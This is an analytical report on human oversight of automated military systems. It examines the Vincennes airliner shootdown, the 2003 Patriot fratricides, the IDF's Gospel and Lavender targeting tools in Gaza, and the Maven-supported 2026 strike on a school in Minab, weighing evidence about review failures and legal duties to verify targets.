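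When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the voice network was free, so that the commanders would not forget the aircraft, and by the end he was shouting. The adviser passed the reports to Rogers as fact without checking them. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. According to Crist, a quick look at the console directly in front of him would have shown that the airliner was climbing.

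Fogarty never established exactly why the coordinator got it wrong. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. The coordinator may instead have read out falling ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or mixed up the two numbers himself. Several colleagues also remembered a low or falling altitude, but this is weak corroboration. One of them recalled 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to the altitude of the airliner's falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the witnesses had reached their conclusions independently.

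Meanwhile, the ship's data link was sending the correct, rising altitude to other vessels. The people closest to Rogers did not look at the altitude Aegis showed, and nobody compared it with the spoken reports and decided to reject it, so it would be misleading to say that the crew overrode the system.

### What USS Sides concluded

USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two of his crew said they had identified the first aircraft as a scheduled airline flight and had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this.

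Critics, including the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, point out that Sides dismissed the aircraft as a threat only seconds before the Vincennes fired. The comparison is fair but limited, because the captain of Sides was judging the danger to his own ship, which the aircraft was not approaching. He also reasoned that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, so he could have reached the same decision about a real fighter. The comparison does show that a crew with a similar radar picture and no gunboats to fight could see that the aircraft was climbing.

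The Vincennes had taken tactical command of Sides a few minutes earlier, but the US Department of Defense timeline records no message passing on the frigate's assessment. The task force commander had no usable real-time data link, so he relied on the Vincennes's own description of the aircraft when he agreed to the attack, on condition that the Vincennes warn it first. Much like the Dutch red card holder at Hawija, he had authority to refuse but no independent evidence.

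### Whether the false reports decided the outcome

American commanders disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe doubted that the altitude report was decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way, because it had left a military airfield during a battle and was flying straight at the ship. In his view, Rogers was entitled to assume the aircraft was connected to the battle until someone proved otherwise, and no one did.

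Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. Their view seems more plausible to me than Crowe's, but it is hardly certain.

Rogers had already let the aircraft pass his 20-mile limit because his sensors had picked up no radar signals matching an F-14. He listed both the military code and the falling altitude among his reasons for firing. An accurate report that the aircraft was climbing would have strengthened the doubts he already had.

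Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the adviser was nonetheless faulted for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers. A US Department of Defense memorandum to Crist called for withdrawing an administrative censure that he had reported.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military software often sets its users up to fail because contractors fix the design before operators have much say in it. On this view, software can meet every technical requirement and still fail the people who need it. Fogarty's finding that Aegis "functioned as designed" does not answer that criticism, since the design kept altitude off the screens that the commanders watched. But the design does not explain everything, because the adviser had the correct altitude on his console.

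### How a Patriot battery classified and fired

Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's automatic firing logic to Safeguard, which was built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's engineers adapted that logic for use at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, where it was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode.

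That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for people to control each step. Hawley accepts this, but says the Army was overconfident after the war and began to rely on automatic mode without preparing its crews to supervise it. He warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

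By 2003 the division of work was roughly as follows. A Patriot battery's radar and computer detected and classified objects. Its crew were supposed to add outside information, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether to fire or intervene. A battalion headquarters coordinated several batteries, and an Air Force authority controlled engagements more widely, but a battery could fire in self-defence without waiting for either.

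### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at the crew. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The board thought much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would have been appropriate.

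The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that if they had used more of it, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, rather than false alarms or the particular threats in Iraq.

The Patriot crew also had little independent evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The battery had not loaded the codes for one IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because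 it received no IFF reply, so the crew's IFF query was not the independent check it appeared to be.

The British summary describes a crew that chose to launch, while Hawley attributes both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, so the Tornado shootdown is not a clear case of a crew failing to veto a shot. Even if the crew approved the launch, they had little means of disputing the classification it was based on.

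### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a "second look" before any Patriot fired. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A battery could still track and classify threats by itself, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In effect, this added an approval step to a system designed to fire unless an operator vetoed it.

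The step failed when electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a possible engagement. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names Lieutenant Nathan White among the dead in the Patriot incidents.

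The order amounted to permission to fire because the system was in automatic mode, whereas in semi-automatic mode a ready launcher still waits for authorisation. The director had the authority to withhold that permission but did not realise he was giving it. By the time he could have known that a shot was under way, he could override the system only by aborting the missile in flight.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not done so, arguing that enough evidence was available after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and says that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Even if the board was right about the evidence on the screens, someone who has just discovered that he fired by accident is badly placed to interpret it in the seconds left.

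### Firing on approval and firing unless vetoed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage or deaths. This is the best argument for supervision by veto, because a moment's confusion can let a real missile through if a crew must approve every interception.

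Failing to intercept a missile can be deadly. In 1991 a Patriot failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* explains that the cause was a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers had already written a fix but did not treat it as urgent, because they assumed crews would not run the system that long without restarting it.

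Patriot's operating method suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 most aircraft in the sky were friendly. Over 30 days there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile just once in a million observations, it would still raise several false alarms. Because a crew would see almost none of these in an ordinary week, it would have little reason to doubt the next one.

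A veto is useful only if the person holding it knows that the system is about to fire, has some reason to doubt it, and can act in time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act but no wider air picture, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown did not know that his order would start an attack. Human approval can also fail, as it did on the Vincennes. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, which gave his team more than a minute to check a number on a console, but nobody did. The legal duty to cancel an attack applies when a mistake becomes apparent, so it did little to protect the passengers while nobody read the evidence of the mistake.

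If a system needs human approval to fire, a crew's hesitation prevents the shot. Approval therefore suits skies where friendly or civilian aircraft greatly outnumber attackers, as they did in both wars. The case for veto, where the system fires unless the crew stops it, is stronger against ballistic missiles because they leave much less time to engage. A force can choose between the two according to the threat, but its crews must always know which one is in effect.

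Dividing the roles did not by itself provide an independent check. Rogers, his adviser and the task force commander held different posts, but all depended on reports from a few console operators. At the Patriot battery, the crew and the computer both relied on the same missing IFF reply. In each case, the most useful check would have come from a different source, such as the altitude display or a wider air picture.

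### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended strengthening the air coordinator's position and relieving the air warfare adviser of his radio duties. Crowe wanted one of these two officers to confirm important reports, particularly any that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire. Both asked the Navy to consider displaying altitude on the large screens. Fogarty also proposed finding a way to make the IFF query follow a selected aircraft, and suggested flying some target drones like airliners in live missile exercises. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist undertook to correct the guidance that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

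These proposals directly address what went wrong, although most would still depend on somebody looking at the right display under stress. Fogarty also noted that naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate", a problem that better displays could not remove.

After the Tornado was shot down, the British board's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of any IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was implementing the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, protected return routes for friendly aircraft and better data links between air defence systems. IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found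 the resolve to fix it.

The board also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. Staffing and vigilance are harder to fix. The Army general in charge of air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the general also worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", a form of automation bias.

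Patriot is still the US Army's primary air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. When Hawley wrote in 2017, it still had both firing modes, and operators could abort a missile in flight. In automatic mode, there were still few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without stopping it. Hawley thought the Army had not fully grasped how much the crowded airspace in which Patriot operated differed from the nuclear war for which engineers had designed its automatic logic.

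## The Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two decision-support software tools to help find targets in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, points intelligence analysts towards buildings and other structures. Lavender covers people who may belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An analyst reviewing a suspected fighter's name faces much less immediate danger than a Patriot crew, and can study the evidence if the organisation allows time.

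Intelligence officers have told journalists anonymously that this review was sometimes a formality lasting about 20 seconds. The IDF denies that it uses the tools this way. Outsiders have no records comparable to the Vincennes data tapes that could settle the matter. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) acknowledge in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is difficult to identify what such a tool contributed to a particular attack without privileged access.

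### What each system does

The IDF's public statement (2024, last updated October 2026) describes the Gospel as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to research. The IDF first used it in operations in 2021. Law professor Michael Schmitt presumes in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024) that the data include satellite images, drone footage, phone intercepts and informants' reports.

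Intelligence sources for +972 Magazine's late 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, described something closer to a list of places to bomb. They said the Gospel automatically recommended attacks on private homes where suspected militants lived, including quite junior ones. The IDF maintains that the Gospel deals only with objects. A house is an object, but if the reason for bombing it is the man who lives there, the recommendation is only as reliable as the evidence about him.

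The IDF's descriptions have also varied. Its spokesperson said on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but the IDF now says that the tools do not generate targets on their own. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the IDF's AI-based targeting centre had produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, compared with about 50 a year previously. The differences may partly reflect loose wording, since "target" can mean either a suggestion or an approved entry on a list, and Kochavi's figure is for a centre that also employed hundreds of people.

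The IDF says it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day during the 2021 operation. Software may not fully explain the increase, because +972 Magazine's sources also described looser limits on civilian deaths.

Accounts of Lavender differ more sharply. According to the press report that Wolf analyses, the software examined data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for them in everyone else. These reportedly included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Anyone whose rating exceeded a chosen threshold became a potential target. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University, gives the reported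 peak number of potential targets as 37,000 people.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reproduces the IDF's reply to the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF also denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. In Schmitt's example of the use the IDF describes, an analyst suspects the caller in an intercepted call about a rocket attack and searches Lavender for everything already known about him.

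In Schmitt's example, the analyst has a reason to suspect the man before opening the database. In the press account, the analyst starts with a name the software has already marked, and the rating is the reason for suspicion. The same software could support both uses, so a description of its design cannot show which was usual.

### From a suggestion to an attack

Under the IDF's stated procedure, a trained analyst must examine the basis for a Gospel suggestion and decide whether the object is a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Other professionals contribute operational, legal and humanitarian assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Schmitt describes a planning cell with legal advisers at this stage, and believes the same sequence applies to people whom analysts research with Lavender.

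Six intelligence officers made the anonymous allegations about Lavender. All six served during the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets, according to Progressive Hub, which republished part of the original report. The table compares their claims, and those of the sources for the earlier Gospel investigation, with the IDF's account.

| Step | What the IDF has stated | What anonymous sources allege |
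|---|---|---|
| Software output | Suggestions for research and organised intelligence | Recommended homes to bomb and people marked as militants |
| Analyst's check | Independent examination of the suggestion and its sources | About 20 seconds for each Lavender name, to check that the person was male |
| Senior intelligence review | Approval of every target by an authorised officer | Sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists |
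| Planning and legal review | A separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike | Expected deaths compared with a standing limit |
| Commander's approval | An individual decision on each strike | A general directive covering all target files within the limit |

One source in the Gospel investigation said that under a standing limit called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. Five sources confirmed that files on private homes contained such predictions. The IDF states that its procedures forbid approving strikes by category and require a separate proportionality assessment for each strike.

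Parts of both accounts could be true, because officers can skip a check that the rules require. But the accounts conflict directly on what the army required. According to the Lavender report, which Longreads (2024) excerpted, in the early stages of the war the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. The IDF says that its binding directives do require an analyst's examination. Neither the directives nor the officers' identities are public, so outsiders cannot easily test either claim.

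### What the short check tested

According to the Lavender report, officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. They treated a woman's name as a software error, because the armed groups had no known female operatives. One officer quoted by Intimacies of Remote Warfare did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human".

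The check would have had some value. Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can catch a false positive, meaning a civilian whom the software has classified as a target. The reviewer can recheck the software's data and judge whether the result is plausible, or apply a fact the software has not used. Wolf considers checking the target's sex an example of the second method.

But the check could catch only women marked by mistake. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of whom are civilians, and two of those ten are women. The check removes the two women and leaves eight civilian men among the 98 remaining names. A man marked because he had inherited a militant's old phone would pass the check without the reviewer learning about the phone.

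If the officers' account is accurate, they were confirming the machine's output rather than validating targets, because they neither vetted the intelligence nor asked whether it made each man a lawful target. The general decision that Hamas fighters were lawful targets had come earlier, and Wolf thinks people probably made it without Lavender. Someone still had to establish that each man was a fighter, and the software had largely done that before the officer saw his name.

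The IDF's procedure would require much more of the analyst, who must consider the sources behind a Gospel suggestion and any other relevant sources. Schmitt understands that analysts can open the raw intelligence, which would let them notice an old report or a doubtful informant.

Even an independent analyst may rely on the same evidence as the tool. The IDF says the tools use intelligence that analysts have already gathered and assessed, so an analyst who rechecks the same sources may repeat an earlier error. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst would need a different source to discover some of those faults, much as the Patriot crew needed evidence other than the missing IFF reply.

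### What a 10% error rate would mean

The officers said the army approved extensive use of Lavender after checking a random sample of its results. According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit concluded from the sample that Lavender was 90% accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites a claim that the IDF considered a 10% error rate tolerable.

"Accuracy" is ambiguous here, but it probably means that about one marked person in ten was not a militant. If it meant that Lavender wrongly marked a tenth of Gaza's civilians, the list would have had more than 200,000 names rather than 37,000. One in ten of the whole reported list would be around 3,700 people. This figure is only an illustration, because the sample size and the method of checking it are unknown. It is also not a count of deaths, because being marked did not necessarily mean being attacked.

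If the sampling happened, it was a useful precaution, because someone must have compared the sampled names with better evidence to decide which were wrong. Commanders would also have learned from it that the next reviewer needed to find roughly one mistake in every ten names. Checking the target's sex could catch these mistakes only if nearly all of the people wrongly listed were women.

A one-in-ten chance of error would not automatically make an attack unlawful. A 90% likelihood easily passes Norway's more-likely-than-not test, though states with stricter standards might reject it. But the army would still have a duty to verify the target. If ten more minutes with the file would have exposed many of the mistakes, and the army could reasonably have spared that time, the list's average accuracy would not justify skipping the extra review.

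The sample also could not keep the software accurate. People move, lend their phones and leave armed groups, and a tool that performs well on one set of names may do worse on another. RUSI's commentary notes that there has been no indication of a process for correcting the model during use. The IDF says it regularly updates the database and verifies its data. This would help with outdated records but would not necessarily correct a misleading pattern the software had learned.

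### Whether anyone else could reject the target

On paper, the senior intelligence officer could reject the analyst's conclusion, a lawyer could object, and the commander could decline the strike. The IDF stresses that the intelligence officers who identify targets do not also decide to attack them. This separation of roles is clearer than NATO's, where one commander can both validate and approve targets.

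The separation protects a misidentified civilian only if one of the later officials reconsiders the identification. A commander may make a careful proportionality judgement, weighing the military value of killing a fighter against the expected civilian deaths, and choose a smaller bomb without ever asking whether the man is a fighter. The Dutch red card holder at Hawija similarly depended on facts he could not check.

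There is some evidence of thorough review later in the process. In Ynetnews' *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes*, an Israeli strike planner describes examining every target in depth, along with the munition, its angle and the likelihood of success. His team also modelled what would happen if the target was in a different room, and sent the estimated deaths to senior officers for approval. But his main example is the bunker of Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, whose identity was in little doubt, so the account is weak evidence that anyone rechecked the case against a junior suspect in Gaza.

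Pressure to produce targets would also have discouraged staff from rejecting them. One member of the IDF's targeting centre told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target deeply, and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. The Jerusalem Post describes a press report that senior Israeli officers debated whether the technology's recommendations had received enough scrutiny. If that report is right, some senior officers shared the worry of outside critics and a few junior officers.

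The most useful evidence missing from the IDF's statement is how many suggestions analysts discarded and how many targets senior officers and commanders refused. If reviewers rejected about a tenth of Lavender's names for good reasons, the allegation of a rubber stamp would look much weaker, but if they rejected almost none, the four separate posts would offer little reassurance.

The last opportunity to catch a mistake comes when the force locates its target. The Lavender report describes another tool, "Where's Daddy?", which alerted operators when a marked person reached home so that the army could attack him there. Wolf points out that this adds a second possible error, because the software may have marked the right man but be wrong about where he is. The Gospel investigation includes Amnesty International's findings on a strike on an apartment building on 10 October 2023 that killed 40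 people. A Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. Nothing published connects that strike to either tool, but it shows why identifying a person correctly is not enough if his location is wrong.

### Whether the tools can be used lawfully

Schmitt argues that neither system is inherently unlawful. An analyst facing thousands of intercepts and images can easily miss the one that shows a building is civilian, and software may find it. Software can also replace outdated information faster than a person could. Schmitt suggests that in some circumstances, an army that failed to use such a tool might breach its duty to take feasible precautions.

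This is a good argument against banning the tools themselves, but it is less useful for judging how the IDF used them. Schmitt acknowledges he has no first-hand knowledge of individual strikes, and he calls the reports of analysts accepting output without further assessment "especially troubling". He also notes that soldiers often distrust machines and may wrongly prefer their own instincts.

Schmitt replies that the 20-second allegation isolates one step of a longer process. That would be a strong answer if a later step examined the evidence that the man was a fighter. Schmitt himself observes that a rocket launcher may be obvious at once, while a possible fighter who is not currently fighting takes much more effort to verify. A man identified by software from his phone records and located at home with his family is one of the difficult cases.

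In a related defence, some Israeli experts say the tools are used at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target, as quoted in Articles of War's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024). Using them early gives others more chances to intervene, but it also gives an early mistake more time to be accepted as fact.

### Human involvement that becomes nominal

Dorsey and Bo argue that the reported Israeli systems do more than assist human decisions. The systems influence which targets people identify, select and nominate, and may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. A person might formally approve every name while the software determines which names get attention, which evidence looks important and how quickly the next file arrives.

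The 2025 case study relies on reports of how the systems were used, so it cannot confirm how often Israeli reviewers deferred to the software. According to the study, answering the criticism would require the IDF to show that reviewers had the time and evidence to reach a different conclusion, and that they sometimes did. A human signature is insufficient because it would look the same after 20 seconds of review as after two hours.

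Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June 2026, warns that the data behind an inference may be unreliable in ways the user cannot see. The user would then have to apply the law to an account of events that they cannot test. The organisation wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards that include meaningful human control.

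The IDF would presumably reply that its rules already forbid analysts to rely on the tools alone, but a tool can be decisive without being the sole basis for a target. If an analyst would never have considered a man without his Lavender rating, and then finds a few ambiguous facts that fit it, the file technically contains other evidence. A moratorium would prevent this, though it might also allow mistakes that better searches would have avoided. If a state won't accept a moratorium, the more practical demand is that the other evidence justify the target by itself.

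### Precautions before the analyst sees a name

Wolf argues that the debate has focused too much on the last human reviewer. He uses the press account of Lavender as an example, without assuming it is true, and looks for earlier decisions that could have reduced the number of civilians on the list.

One such decision is which characteristics to use. Moving house often does not make anyone a lawful target, and in a war zone it may be a poor sign of membership in an armed group. Wolf calls such characteristics proxies, because they stand in for the fact that matters legally. Several weak proxies can be informative together. In Wolf's invented example, a person with all ten characteristics has a 90% chance of being a target, while someone with eight has a 70% chance. An army therefore has to test the combination and measure how many civilians it flags.

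Someone also has to set the threshold at which the software marks a person as a target. Wolf imagines a strict threshold at which 99% of the people marked are real targets but the software misses half of all targets. Lowering the threshold finds more fighters but also marks more civilians. The threshold therefore determines how many innocent people appear in the queue, and an analyst reviewing one name at a time cannot undo that choice.

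Other precautions include choosing a slower method with fewer errors, or having reviewers check a more discriminating fact than a person's sex. Wolf does not assume that people working unaided would do better, since software does not inherently produce more false positives. He reads the duty to verify to mean that a commander who accepts a careless threshold cannot rely on a tired analyst to correct it.

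The word "feasible" is the difficulty because, as Wolf accepts, it lets an army consider drawbacks such as delay, extra staff or fighters who escape. Halving the error rate is worth much more when two names in ten are wrong than when one in a hundred is, so an army can more easily refuse a further improvement when its software already performs well. An army could also use this reasoning to say that it had too many names to check any of them properly.

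Human Rights Watch answers that an army cannot choose an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems right for most attacks on suspected fighters in their homes, where the army could have raised the threshold or sent fewer names forward. It is less convincing when a fighter is about to launch an attack, because the enemy then controls the timing. But the allegation about Lavender concerns tens of thousands of people marked on the basis of their data, and the IDF could decide how many of them its analysts had to review each day.

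## The Maven Smart System and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American intelligence records still listed the building as part of the naval base next door, although it had been a school for about ten years. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir.

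Critics of the Israeli tools in Gaza mainly objected that people approved the software's output with too little scrutiny. The most serious allegation about Minab is that people removed a check by overruling a computer system. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date.

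The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Much of the evidence therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### What Maven does and what people still decide

Project Maven began as a response to a shortage of analysts. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Satellites made the problem worse. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images.

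The programme has two main parts, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The first is image recognition, or computer vision, which engineers trained on drone and satellite footage. The second is the Maven Smart System, which combines information from drones, radar, satellites and text reports on one display. Google was the military's first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its part in targeting, and Palantir replaced it.

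By the time of the Iran war, Maven was helping staff to develop targets, match weapons to them and plan missions, as well as to find objects. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a March 2026 talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated plans for the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions.

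O'Connor reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the Pentagon, puts the later total at 13,500 strikes and reports that Maven supported almost all of them. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every regional command already used it.

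The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, stressed in March that humans always make the final decision on targets. No published evidence contradicts him, but people should be responsible for more than the final decision. Under American doctrine, targeting officers must also keep target data current and review intelligence from every available source. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that they may not simply accept a label in a database. The failure at Minab began with these earlier checks, well before anyone approved the strike.

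### A school that the database listed as a naval building

The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. The school building had once belonged to the IRGC base, and Just Security dates its separation to between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The new occupants painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink.

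Commercial satellite images showed these changes. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings in a 2018 image. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. American human intelligence from southern Iran was thin, but an analyst could have identified the building without a source in Minab.

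The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with target intelligence, still classified the building as part of the naval base. CENTCOM officers reportedly used that entry to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images. The entry was presumably correct when first written. The rest of the block remained a lawful target, so an analyst who looked there for signs of the IRGC would have found them.

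An American analyst had noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The remarks never reached the people who prepared the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the DIA oversees two target databases, MIDB and MARS, and that a planned transition between them is running late. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, a DIA spokesperson said the agency's analysts do thorough work.

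The spokesperson was partly right, because an analyst had done the work. The intelligence community had the correct information for almost seven years but no reliable way to attach it to the target. In the American division of labour, this was a failure of vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. An analyst who doubts an entry needs a way to suspend it, or at least to make the doubt visible to everyone who uses the entry later, and a remark in another system did neither.

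### The strike and its casualties

American and Israeli air strikes began across Iran at 9:45 a.m. local time. A Minab resident told Amnesty International that school staff started calling parents at around 10:00 to ask them to collect their children (*Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). The provincial governor said the first missile hit the school at 10:45, while a teacher who survived remembered it hitting at about 11:16.

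That teacher's testimony appears in the Airwars (2026) incident record. She said a second missile hit less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that staff had moved a group of students to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too. According to some reports, there were three missiles.

Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and reports at least 95 wounded. In April, the Minab prosecutor announced a total of 156 dead, including a six-month-old foetus. He counted 120 dead students, 73 boys and 47 girls. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors, although many news reports describe it as a girls' school.

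Earlier totals were higher. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead in March and The Truth International reported 175, while Cohen cites Iranian state media's count of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, which may explain some of the difference. The two later counts, 156 and 157, are probably the most reliable because investigators matched them to named people.

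The choice of weapon removed one of the usual chances to catch the mistake, because a Tomahawk cruise missile has no crew who can look at a building and see a playground. For a planned strike on a fixed address, someone had to make the last check of the file against recent images of the building before launch. The published accounts describe no such check.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

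Cohen reported that senior commanders approved strikes, including the one that hit the school, despite warnings in "critical databases" that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the mistake. Nobody has published the wording of the warnings, the number of targets they covered or the names of the commanders.

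The override resembles the one in the imagined warehouse strike, where the duty officer dismisses an alert about families, but that alert concerned a particular danger. A warning about old intelligence means only that nobody has confirmed the record recently. Many old records of military bases are still correct, so an officer can dismiss such warnings repeatedly without harm and come to regard them as a formality.

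The commanders may have had a serious military reason for going ahead. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and attacks of that kind depend on surprise. If the warnings covered much of the target list, a full review might have delayed the operation or given Iranian forces time to disperse.

This would justify striking some targets on imperfect intelligence, but it is a weak reason for striking this one. Commanders could have started the war on time and delayed strikes on targets whose entries carried warnings until someone had checked them. The building could not move, and although its occupants might have left, the old entry was poor evidence that anyone of military importance was inside.

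The check need not have taken long. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a fixed site with a recent commercial image and an online map, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 analysts. Many targets would need much longer, especially buildings whose military use can't be seen from above. The school would probably have been quick to check because it had painted walls and its own website. The United States and Israel also chose when to begin the war, so they largely set their own deadline.

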